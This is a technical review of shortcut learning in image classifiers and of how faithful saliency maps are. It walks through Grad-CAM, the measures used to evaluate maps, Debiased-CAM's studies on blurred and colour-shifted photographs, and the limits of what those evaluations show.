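# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the faithfulness of debiased saliency maps

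## Shortcuts, saliency maps and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. These examples often contain shortcuts, which are cues that go with the label but are not part of its meaning. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well on photographs of cows by detecting grass. A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails when the cue and label no longer occur together, such as when a cow stands on a beach.

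A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by its supposed importance to the classifier's prediction. Developers use these maps to search for shortcuts, and researchers who try to remove a shortcut often show that the heat has moved from the background to the object. But the classifier's accuracy, its reliance on the shortcut and the position of the heat can each change while the other two stay the same. A map that highlights a cow is therefore weak evidence that the classifier no longer relies on the grass behind it.

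### Why ordinary training rewards a shortcut

In ordinary training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's predictions are on labelled images, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. Nothing in this procedure indicates which part of an image the label refers to. If images of cows reliably include grass, detecting grass reduces the error about as well as detecting the shape of a cow, and it is often easier.

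*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many failures of this kind together by defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Many rules fit the training images. Fewer also fit new images from the same source, as in an ordinary test set, and fewer still work under a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between training and test data. The intended rule passes both the ordinary test and the shifted one, while a shortcut passes only the first.

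"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve the task, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or the position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended one. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the label.

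Several parts of the training procedure push a network towards the simple cue. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, creates little pressure to keep learning once the network has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimisers favour simple functions. The loss is also averaged over examples, so rare exceptions have little influence. If 95 of every 100 cow photographs show grass and no other class does, a grass detector gets 95 of the 100 right, and only the other five push the network towards anything better. Architecture can help or hurt. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, could not have used the position shortcut in the toy task. More data does not generally solve the problem, because large collections contain the same regularities as small ones.

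The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that validation and test images often share the shortcut with the training images, so average accuracy overstates how well the model will generalise. One pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues discuss did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

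### Marks, backgrounds and image-wide properties

Some shortcuts are marks in one place, such as the metal token or the copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs that led a well-known classifier to label them "horse". Other shortcuts are backgrounds, such as grass behind cows or snow behind wolves. A shortcut can also be a property of the picture with no specific location, such as blur, a colour cast or surface texture.

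Saliency maps work best for shortcuts that are localized marks, such as a copyright tag. A heat map shows a location but not which property at that location affected the prediction. When it highlights a copyright tag, the location is nearly enough to identify the cue, since there is little else in that corner. A highlighted background is harder to interpret, because the cue could be the snow, the trees or just the brightness. If the cue is an image-wide property, the map may give no hint of it. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". A heat map on the animal's body would look much the same whether the network used texture or shape.

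In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs, after showing them its results on similar ones. Participants who saw saliency maps for those examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The maps drew attention to particular parts of objects, but they do not show general attributes such as colour and contrast, which do not belong to any single group of pixels.

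### Shortcuts and corruptions

Blur can also do harm without being a shortcut. A corruption is a degradation of the image, such as blur or a colour shift, that need not be associated with any particular label. Blur that is equally likely in every class removes detail and doesn't help the network predict the label. It becomes a shortcut when most photographs of one class are blurred and most of the others are sharp, and it then raises accuracy on data that resembles the training data.

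Researchers test robustness to image damage and reliance on shortcuts in different ways. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, measures robustness by applying 15 corruptions to standard test images of every class. In other datasets on their list, image quality is tied to class during training, and the drop in accuracy on clean test images measures how much the classifier relies on that shortcut.

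The word "debiased" covers remedies for both problems. Debiased-CAM corrects the saliency maps of blurred photographs, so the "bias" there is a corruption. In work on birds and their backgrounds, it is a shortcut. A remedy for one problem may not fix the other. A network that handles blurred photographs well may still use blur as a clue to the label. If it doesn't use that clue, it may still fail on blurred photographs because it cannot recognize the object.

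### How the maps work

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described the input-gradient map, which scores each pixel by how much a small change to that pixel changes the class score. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. For a colour image, each pixel's score is the largest absolute gradient across its colour channels.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method blends a baseline image (usually all black) step by step into the real one, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's change in value from baseline to real image. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real image and its output for the baseline.

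*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron typically receives a share in proportion to its contribution in the forward pass. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

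These methods can give different results for the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so an input-gradient map gives the variable no importance, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1.

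A saliency map whose values add up to the correct total can still be wrong. Bach and colleagues show that many ways of dividing up the score conserve the total, and that some of them have no sensible interpretation. Integrated gradients is defended as the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof of this uniqueness fixes the family of methods and the path from baseline to image in advance.

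### Grad-CAM on a 2×2 grid

Most of the experiments on debiased maps use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in the paper *Grad-CAM*. It works on the late layers of a convolutional network. Each of these layers holds a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In VGG-16, a widely used network, the last grids measure 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero:

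$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here *y* is the score of the chosen class, *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map, *i* and *j* index its cells, and *Z* is the number of cells. The weight α_k is therefore the average slope of the class score with respect to that feature map. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map *L* shows only evidence in favour of the class.

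Suppose two feature maps cover a 2×2 grid. The first has the value 4 on a cell that contains the object, the second has the value 3 on a neighbouring background cell, and both are zero elsewhere. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the Grad-CAM map is 2 on the object cell and 3 on the background cell, so 40% of the heat lies on the object. If debiasing cuts the second map's weight to 0.1, the background cell drops to 0.3 and the object's share of the heat rises to 2 / 2.3, or 87%.

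| | Object weight | Background weight | Heat on object | Heat on background | Share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Background weight cut | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 87% |
| Object weight raised | 5 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 87% |

The feature maps are identical in all three rows, so the debiased network still detects the background as strongly as before. Debiasing changed how much the later computation uses the background. Retraining only the last layer on data with the old link between background and label could bring the shortcut back.

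The last row of the table shows that the object's share of the map can rise without the background contributing any less to the class score. In the simplest kind of network, where the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, each cell of the Grad-CAM map equals that cell's contribution to the score. Cutting the background weight lowers the background's contribution from 3 to 0.3 and gives the object 87% of the map. Raising the object weight to 5 gives the object the same 87%, but the background still contributes 3.

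In more complicated networks, Grad-CAM's weights are local slopes and may not match each feature map's contribution to the class score. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) masked an image so that only the region under one feature map stayed visible, and recorded how far the class score rose. Of the three feature maps in their example, the one over an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight but raised the score the least.

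### What the measures measure

Localisation is how much of a saliency map falls on the object or on a region that an expert has outlined. It comes in three common versions, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) sets side by side:

- The share inside a box divides the heat within a hand-drawn box around the object by all the heat in the map.
- Intersection over union turns the map into a region by keeping only cells above some fraction of the maximum, and often draws a box around that region. It then divides the area that this region shares with the hand-drawn box by the area that the two cover together.
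- The pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), takes the single hottest point and counts a hit if it lies on the object.

The small grid shows how much information these scores can leave out. Before debiasing, the hottest cell is background, so the pointing game records a miss. Both cells exceed a cut-off at 20% of the maximum, so intersection over union is one half. When the background weight falls to 0.1, the pointing game records a hit and the background cell drops below the cut-off. Intersection over union is then a perfect 1, even though 13% of the heat is still on the background. Raising the object weight to 5 gives the same result on all three measures.

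Reference agreement is how closely a map matches another map that researchers treat as correct, such as the map for the unblurred version of the same photograph. The work on Debiased-CAM calls this agreement "faithfulness", but a map can match its reference without showing what the prediction depends on. If the classifier relied on grass in the sharp photograph, a map for the blurred photograph that matches the map for the sharp one will highlight the grass, even if the prediction for the blurred photograph depends on something else.

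Faithfulness, in the stricter sense, is how well a map shows what the model's output depends on, whether or not a person would approve of it. A researcher has to change the image to test it. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the saliency maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for its predecessor, CAM. Grad-CAM did better than the existing methods they compared, but the correlation is weak. Wang and colleagues kept only the half of each image that the map marked as most important and measured how much the score fell. The average drop was 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 31.5% for their own method.

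Sundararajan and colleagues object that in tests like these, the score can fall just because the altered image looks unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad map from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the image.

A model's reliance on a cue is how far its prediction changes when someone adds, removes or swaps the cue and keeps the rest of the image. Measuring it requires no saliency map. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) measured it for a skin cancer classifier. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the benign images in the dataset and in none of the malignant ones. When the researchers painted skin over the patches in benign test images, the classifier's prediction switched to "malignant" for 21.1% of those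 images. They then pasted patches into malignant images, taking care not to cover the lesion. The prediction switched to "benign" for 69.5% of the malignant images that the classifier had got right.

The two numbers differ a good deal, so a figure for reliance is hard to interpret without the direction of the change. The two directions still differed after Nauta and colleagues debiased the classifier by painting over the patches in the training images and retraining it. Removing patches from test images now caused errors on only 0.6% of the benign ones, but inserting patches still flipped the prediction for 33.5% of the malignant ones. The removal figure alone would suggest that the debiasing had worked. The researchers suspect that the new classifier responded unpredictably to patches because it had never seen one in training. Painting skin over the same spots did not flip predictions in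 this way, so the patches themselves caused the errors, not the loss of whatever they covered.

### A faithful map of a biased model shows the shortcut

In the first row of the table, the background contributes 3 of the 5 points in the class score, so a faithful map of that classifier has to put 60% of its heat on the background. A map with all its heat on the object would get a perfect localisation score but misrepresent the classifier.

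So localisation cannot measure how good a map is unless one already knows how the model works. Heat on the background may mean that the model uses the background or that the map is poor. A map that highlights the object may likewise be correct, or it may fail to show a shortcut. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes a similar point about the pointing game, where the misses may be the most informative cases because they can indicate that the classifier uses an unexpected part of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues add that context can legitimately contribute to a prediction, as with an image of a butterfly on a leaf where some of the importance falls on the leaf.

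Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The location alone could not identify the cue, but it suggested gender, and a count confirmed that the search results were skewed: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%.

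Not every saliency method reliably exposes shortcuts in this way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce maps that don't depend on the model or its training data. They compare these methods to edge detection, which traces outlines in any picture without a trained network. Such a map can look convincing because the object has clear outlines, even if the classifier ignores the object.

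People can also misread the maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at saliency maps for photographs with captions on them and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

One way around these difficulties is to treat the map as a hypothesis and test it on the model. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring patterns in the maps of a trained network, then intervenes inside the network at the places the maps mark to see whether performance changes.

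### Two trade-offs

One drawback attributed to debiasing is that it can lower accuracy on familiar data while raising it on shifted data. A shortcut predicts the label in the familiar data, so a classifier that stops using it loses information there and gains accuracy only where the link between shortcut and label has weakened or reversed. Average accuracy on familiar images reflects the loss but little of the gain. Studies of birds and backgrounds therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst.

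The loss from retraining can be small. In the skin cancer study, retraining lowered sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions that the classifier catches) from 0.902 to 0.868 on the ordinary test set, and raised specificity (the share of benign lesions it clears) from 0.750 to 0.775. On malignant images with an inserted patch, sensitivity rose from 0.191 to 0.512. This gain is much larger than the loss, but the retrained classifier is still poor because it misses almost half of the cancers in the patched images.

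The other trade-off is between accuracy and map quality. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works only on networks that average their last feature maps and pass the averages straight to the output layer. To use it on VGG-16, a developer has to rebuild and retrain the network, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raises the share of images whose top prediction is wrong from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM doesn't change the network, so it does not reduce its accuracy.

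Classification performance can also fall when developers add an attribution loss, a training penalty on the saliency map itself, usually for highlighting areas outside the object. Training then has two goals, and the weights that best satisfy both may not be the ones that classify best. But performance does not always fall. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work by Rieger and colleagues, who penalised a skin cancer classifier for giving importance to the coloured patches and recorded a modest improvement in performance.

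When such a penalty does lower accuracy on familiar images, the classifier may have stopped using a shortcut that helped on those images, in which case accuracy on shifted images should rise. If accuracy on shifted images stays flat or also falls, the penalty has probably just made the task harder to learn.

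## Debiased-CAM: saliency maps for blurred photographs

Blurring a photograph lowers a classifier's accuracy and shifts the regions that its saliency maps highlight. Developers usually address the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning, or training the network further on blurred photographs with their correct labels. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*, found that fine-tuning restores some of the accuracy but does much less to correct the maps. In one of their examples, the Grad-CAM map for the label "fish" highlights the fish when the photograph is sharp. When the photograph is blurred, the map highlights the man holding the fish instead, and after fine-tuning it still highlights the wrong place.

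Fine-tuning, like ordinary training, scores only the label, so a network that predicts "fish" gets the same score whether its prediction depends on the fish or on the man. Zhang and colleagues added an attribution loss, which penalizes differences between the saliency map for a blurred photograph and the map for the sharp version. Because the sharp photograph's map was the target, nobody had to draw boxes around objects.

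The blur in this work is a corruption and not a shortcut, because the researchers blurred photographs of every class.

### Training a network to match a clean map

The method, Debiased-CAM, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on sharp photographs.
2. Compute its Grad-CAM map for each sharp training photograph and keep that map as the target.
3. Build a second network that outputs a Grad-CAM map as well as a label, in such a way that training can change the map.
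4. Train the second network on blurred copies. From each copy it has to produce the correct label and the map that the ordinary network produced from the sharp original.

After training, the second network needs only the blurred photograph. This suits one of the researchers' intended uses, a wearable camera that blurs its pictures to protect privacy.

The third step is the hard one because Grad-CAM weights each feature map by a gradient, and training on the resulting saliency map requires another gradient, that of the saliency map with respect to the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Grad-CAM calculation as a second branch of the network. This branch takes an extra input that selects a class, and it outputs the saliency map for that class. Its layers have no trainable weights, but they pass the error in the saliency map back to the classifier's last convolutional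 layer and the fully connected layers after it.

In Debiased-CAM, training can change the heat map only by changing the classifier's own weights, so the result remains a true Grad-CAM map of the network that makes the prediction. A separate network trained to draw heat maps could learn to draw convincing ones that had nothing to do with the classifier.

The full version has three losses, one for each output:

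$$L(w) = \begin{pmatrix} L_y(y,\ \hat{y}(w)) \\ \omega_M\, L_M(\tilde{M},\ \hat{M}(w)) \\ \omega_b\, L_b(b,\ \hat{b}(w)) \end{pmatrix}$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, and the two ω's set how much the map and the blur level count relative to the label.

- The label loss *L_y* compares the predicted label ŷ with the correct label *y*. On its own, it is ordinary fine-tuning.
- The map loss *L_M* compares M̂, the map for the blurred copy, with M̃, the ordinary network's map for the sharp photograph. It gives the network information that the label lacks, namely where the ordinary network found its evidence.
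- The blur loss *L_b* compares the network's estimate of the blur level with the true level *b*. The researchers added it so that one network could handle photographs with an unknown amount of blur.

Zhang and colleagues report that estimating the blur level also improved the labels and maps. Their main comparison cannot confirm this, because every debiased network they trained on mixed blur levels used the blur loss.

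They also tested a simpler design that has no second branch and adds the map penalty directly to the label loss. They say the penalty's gradient is zero in this design, so it should have no effect on training. But at the strongest blur, this design improved the maps by 42% over the ordinary network, compared with 21% for fine-tuning. Either the penalty did affect the weights or the two training runs differed in another way. The design with the separate branch improved the maps by 71%.

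### Five simulation studies

The researchers tested the method on five tasks, mostly using Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. For classification, they measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (labeled "accuracy" in the table below), which is high when a network finds most members of each class with few false alarms. For captioning, they used BLEU-4, which measures how closely the four-word sequences in a caption match those in human captions.

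Debiased-CAM measured map quality by reference agreement, which here is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between a network's saliency map for a degraded image and the ordinary network's map for the clean version of that image.

The first study used ImageNette, a set of 13,395 photographs in ten classes such as fish, church and garbage truck. The researchers scaled the photographs to at most 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and applied Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 32 pixels. The second study used 44,902 pictures from wearable cameras, which the network labelled with activities such as biking or watching TV. In the third, a network wrote captions for blurred photographs from the COCO collection. The fourth reused the wearable-camera pictures and shifted their colours towards orange or blue, as a camera with the wrong white balance would.

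The table shows the change relative to the ordinary network on the same degraded images. Both the fine-tuned and the debiased networks had trained on a mixture of degradation levels.

| Test images | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: map agreement | Debiased: accuracy | Debiased: map agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, strongest blur | +29% | +20% | +45% | +63% |
| Wearable camera, strongest blur | +140% | +44% | +302% | +181% |
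| Wearable camera, no blur | −10% | −25% | −4% | −14% |
| Captioning (BLEU-4), strongest blur | +38% | +124% | +41% | +207% |
| Wearable camera, strongest orange shift | +1% | −5% | +7% | +6% |
| Wearable camera, strongest blue shift | −1% | −12% | +5% | −2% |

These gains are relative, so some of the largest start from a low base. On the wearable-camera pictures, the ordinary network's performance fell steeply as blur increased, leaving a lot of room for improvement. All the captioning networks did poorly at every blur level, and their maps matched the targets poorly even when the blur was slight.

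On ImageNette, debiasing helped more as the blur increased. At a blur standard deviation of 8 pixels, it improved accuracy by 1% and map agreement by 5%. At 16 pixels, it improved them by 9% and 19%, while fine-tuning improved both by 6%.

In the colour study, by contrast, fine-tuning on colour-shifted pictures barely changed accuracy but made the maps worse at every colour temperature, by between 5% and 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shifted pictures were too similar to the originals for fine-tuning to improve the classifier. That explains the flat accuracy but not why the maps got worse. They probably got worse because many settings of the weights classify equally well but produce different maps, and the label loss doesn't keep the network near the setting it started from.

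A lower score does not necessarily mean a worse map, because the target is the ordinary network's own map. On a picture with no colour shift, the ordinary network matches the target perfectly, so any other network can only score lower. The fine-tuned network's largest loss, 16%, was on these pictures. Some of the apparent damage may therefore show only that fine-tuning changed the network.

The fifth study, which Zhang and colleagues added in the 2022 version of the paper, used 4,584 outdoor scenes. They blended daytime and night-time views in different proportions, and the network had to recognise attributes such as "snowy", "sunny" and "dawn or dusk". As with blur, they report that the maps drifted as the scenes got darker, and that the debiased network's maps drifted least. But the daytime map is a doubtful target for this task. Whether a scene is sunny depends on the light, which the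 researchers changed, so a good classifier might have reason to use different parts of the darker picture.

### Do accuracy and map agreement rise together?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their map loss improved both accuracy and maps, with no trade-off. The ImageNette results support this. At every blur level they tested, the debiased network was at least as accurate as the fine-tuned one and scored higher on map agreement.

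In the other studies the two measures often came apart:

- In captioning, debiasing improved map agreement far more than fine-tuning did (207% against 124%), but the captions were hardly any better (41% against 38%).
- A captioning network fine-tuned only on the strongest blur wrote slightly worse captions than the ordinary network, by 6%, while its map agreement more than doubled.
- On heavily blurred wearable-camera pictures, a debiased network trained at that one blur level had the best maps, but the one trained on mixed levels was more accurate.
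- In the colour study, the debiased network trained on mixed levels was 4% to 7% more accurate than the ordinary one at all seven colour temperatures. Its map agreement was lower at five of them.

According to the paper's text, debiasing improved both measures in the colour study. For the network trained on mixed levels, the paper's table shows improvements in both only for the two strongest orange shifts.

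On unblurred wearable-camera pictures, the mixed-level debiased network was 4% less accurate than the ordinary network, and its maps agreed less with the target. Fine-tuning on mixed levels reduced both measures more. A developer who expects mostly sharp pictures would have to weigh these losses against the gains on blurred ones.

When the researchers repeated the wearable-camera study with other networks, three newer designs had similar accuracy at each blur level, but their map agreement differed more. A related paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), measured how much saliency maps changed when networks went from transfer learning to fine-tuning. All the networks had classification scores above 99%, but which designs seemed to have stable maps depended on the saliency method. Debiased-CAM's results are all for Grad-CAM, so they may not hold for other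 kinds of map. Zhang and colleagues expect blur to do more damage to fine-grained maps, such as those from integrated gradients.

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a later method from a different team, separates the map penalty from training on labels. It makes two copies of a trained network, freezes one, and uses the frozen copy's maps for clean images as targets. It then adjusts the other copy until its maps for both the clean and corrupted versions match those targets. This step uses no labels, and the team warns that it can lower accuracy when used alone, so AR2 alternates it with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images.

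On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small pictures with 15 types of corruption, the untreated network had a corruption error of 94.2. This score is relative to a baseline, so it can exceed 100. Fine-tuning alone reduced the error to 82.0, and AR2 reduced it to 30.4. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding errors were 73.2, 69.2 and 48.7. Accuracy on clean images changed little.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that correcting the maps makes a network more robust. AugMix, which trains on altered copies of images and uses no saliency maps, reached 42.5 on CIFAR-10-C with one network for all corruptions, whereas AR2 trained a separate network for each corruption and included that corruption in its training images. The AR2 paper also illustrates the improvement in the maps with eight groups of examples but does not measure it across the test set.

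AR2's gains may come from matching class scores rather than from the position of the heat in the maps. AR2 uses CAM on networks where the class score equals the average of the map plus a constant. It keeps the final weights fixed, so a network that matches the clean map also matches the clean class score. If the network matches the scores for all the leading classes, it will usually give the corrupted picture the same label as the clean one, wherever the heat lies. A useful control would be to match the class scores alone and ignore the maps. The team compared AR2 with plain fine-tuning, which matches neither the scores nor the maps, so the comparison cannot show whether the position of the heat made any difference.

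### Two user studies

Zhang and colleagues also ran two studies to test whether people preferred the debiased maps and made better decisions with them. Both studies used the same ten ImageNette photographs, one from each class, with no blur, weak blur (16 pixels) or strong blur (32 pixels). The researchers compared three kinds of map: the ordinary network's map for the sharp photograph, its displaced map for the blurred one, and the debiased network's map for the blurred one.

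In the first study, 32 online workers looked at each sharp photograph with its label and marked which squares of a five-by-five grid they thought mattered most for the label. They then saw the photograph at one of the three blur levels, with all three maps side by side, and rated how well each map represented the label.

The clean maps matched the participants' choices best. On blurred photographs, the debiased maps achieved 69% to 79% of the clean maps' agreement with those choices, and the displaced maps achieved 21% to 44%. The ratings for blurred photographs followed the same order. On a ten-point scale, the clean maps averaged 7.8, the debiased maps 6.0 to 7.2 depending on the blur, and the displaced maps 3.0 to 5.0.

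The paper calls this measure "truthfulness", but the participants had no information about what the network used. They judged whether the heat was where a person would expect it. One objected that a map was "totally off" because there was no garbage truck where the heat was. That is a good reason to find the map unhelpful, but the map could still be truthful, because a network can base its prediction on a part of the picture where there is no truck.

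The second study was closer to practical use. The researchers analysed 1,085 trials from 155 new participants, who each saw seven of the ten photographs. In each trial, the participant saw a photograph at one of the three blur levels, the camera's label and one of the three maps, and then divided 100 percentage points among the possible labels. The researchers counted the answer as correct if the true label received the most points. The participant then saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again.

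| | Displaced map | Debiased map |
|---|---|---|
| Weak blur: labelling error | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Weak blur: confidence in the true label | 75.4% | 82.8% |
| Weak blur: helpfulness rating (−3 to +3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Strong blur: helpfulness rating (−3 to +3) | −0.49 | 0.60 |

With weak blur, participants made about half as many errors with the debiased map as with the displaced one. One wrote that the heat map suggested a fish they could not otherwise have recognised. With strong blur, about a fifth of answers were wrong, and the debiased map did not improve decisions, though participants still rated it more helpful. Some admitted to following the camera because they had no other evidence, including one who accepted the label "french horn" but said they were "flying a bit blind".

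The evidence that debiased maps improve decisions is weaker than the halved error rate suggests. The researchers made many comparisons, so they treated a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the maps had no effect. The effect of map type on correct labelling had a p-value of 0.043, which misses that threshold, while the effects on the ratings had p-values below 0.0001. So the study shows convincingly that people liked the debiased maps better, but only suggests that the maps helped them choose the right label.

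The study's comparisons also limit what a developer can conclude from it. The displaced maps came from the ordinary network, which had never trained on blurred photographs. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned network's maps on people, so part of the benefit might come simply from training on blurred images. The study had no condition without a map, so the lower error rate could mean that debiased maps help, that displaced maps mislead, or both.

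### Matching the clean map and being faithful

Debiased-CAM treats the ordinary network's map for the sharp photograph as correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and recommend that people check these target maps first. If the maps highlight a shortcut, the map loss rewards the second network for highlighting it too.

*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) makes a similar assumption. It trains a "student" network to match the saliency maps of a "teacher", so that cues that did not affect the teacher's output do not affect the student's either. It assumes the teacher learned few shortcuts, either because it trained on a very large and varied dataset or because its data had no such bias. Debiased-CAM's ordinary network trained on sharp photographs from the same dataset, which removes the blur but not any shortcuts in the dataset.

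The displaced maps may not have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that, for the networks without debiasing, these maps "truly reflect the model reasoning" and that the problem is their clash with what users expect. By this account, the heat on the man faithfully explained a bad prediction process. Perhaps many training photographs of fish also showed someone holding the fish, and the network used the person as a clue once blur had hidden the fins. A developer would want to know this, and a displaced map would be the first sign of it.

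After debiasing, the map highlights the fish again. This could mean that the prediction no longer depends on the man, or only that the map no longer highlights him. The second could happen even with a true Grad-CAM map, as a small example shows. Suppose a network classifies photographs as "fish" or "dog" using one detector for fins and another for people. Both respond equally strongly to a photograph, each in a different part of it. The table shows how many points each detector adds to each class score.

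| | Fins to "fish" | Person to "fish" | Person to "dog" | Lead of "fish" over "dog" | Share of "fish" heat on person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 60% |
| After | 2 | 0 | −3 | 5 | 0% |

The network's probabilities depend only on the difference between the "fish" and "dog" scores. Before retraining, the person in the photograph adds 3 points to "fish". Afterwards, the person takes 3 points from "dog" instead, which has the same effect on the difference. Removing the person reduces the lead of "fish" from 5 to 2 in both cases. The two networks make the same predictions for every photograph and rely on the person equally.

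But their maps are different. Grad-CAM normally uses the score of one class before the network converts the scores into probabilities, so the map for "fish" loses all its heat on the person. The map for "dog" shows no heat there either, because Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero. A map loss would reward this change even though the network's behaviour stayed the same.

Nothing in the results suggests that Debiased-CAM's networks found this solution. Their accuracy on blurred photographs rose, so training must have changed more than the maps. Still, higher accuracy does not show that the networks stopped relying on the man. The measures in the simulation studies compare maps with other maps, and the user studies compare maps with people's expectations, so neither tests what the networks rely on. A researcher could test this by painting out the man in blurred photographs and comparing how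 far the "fish" score falls before and after debiasing.

*AgroVisNet* (2026), which introduces a network for recognising leaf diseases in radish, potato and pointed gourd, includes checks closer to what is needed. Masking images according to the saliency map lowered the network's confidence by 41.5% on average with Grad-CAM and by 61.6% with a variant, Grad-CAM++. The smaller drop means that Grad-CAM kept more of what the network needed. When the developers replaced some of the trained weights with random ones, the maps faded to a nearly uniform field, which shows that they depended on what the network had learned and were not just tracing the outlines of the leaf.

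Zhang and colleagues suggest that map training could teach a biased network, like the doctor-and-nurse classifier, to rely less on sensitive features such as faces. But they also warn that a developer could misuse the technique to "make an unfair model appear fair". An auditor who saw a saliency map highlight the stethoscope might approve a classifier that still used gender.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer who trains on a map loss and then checks the result with the same kind of map is measuring the quantity the network was trained to improve. Swapping the suspected cue, or looking at groups where it points to the wrong label, tests behaviour that the map loss did not directly optimise.

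### Newer work on maps under corruption

Recent studies differ from Debiased-CAM on which corruptions move a map most. In pilot tests for Debiased-CAM, Zhang and colleagues found moderate shifts for snow, fog and frost, small ones for Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, and very little effect from changes in brightness and contrast. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared clean and corrupted maps for networks that diagnose malaria from images of blood smears. In its example from EfficientNet, the network with the least stable maps, the Grad-CAM map stayed fairly stable under severe blur but shifted markedly under severe Gaussian noise. The parasite lies near the centre of the image, which may explain the difference, because a coarse map can stay in roughly the right place even when blur has removed the detail.

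Other researchers try to make maps stable without giving the network a target map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction despite small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. The resulting maps highlighted fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the input. But adversarial training could also make the maps less stable relative to the network's output. Smoothing the feature maps during training recovered this stability and largely preserved faithfulness.

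A saliency map can be stable without being informative. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability index of 1 / (1 + drift), where drift is the average amount by which an explanation changes under small, realistic changes to the input. A map that never changes gets a perfect score of 1, so a method that highlighted the centre of every photograph would score perfectly without using the network. Reference agreement is a little harder to achieve, because the target differs from picture to picture.

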